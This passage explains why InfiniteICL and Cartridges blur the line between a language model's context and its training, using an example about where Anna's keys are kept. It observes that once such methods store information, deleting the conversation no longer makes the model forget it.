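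InfiniteICL and Cartridges are the hardest cases to classify as context or training. If someone used InfiniteICL on the sentence about Anna's keys, the model would first read "blue tin" in its context. In a later session, the sentence would be gone, and the same answer would come from training. Cartridges would also change the source from context to training, but it would store the information in a cache. For someone who wants the model to forget where the keys are, the place the information is stored matters more than which kind of memory it is called, because deleting the conversation would no longer be enough.
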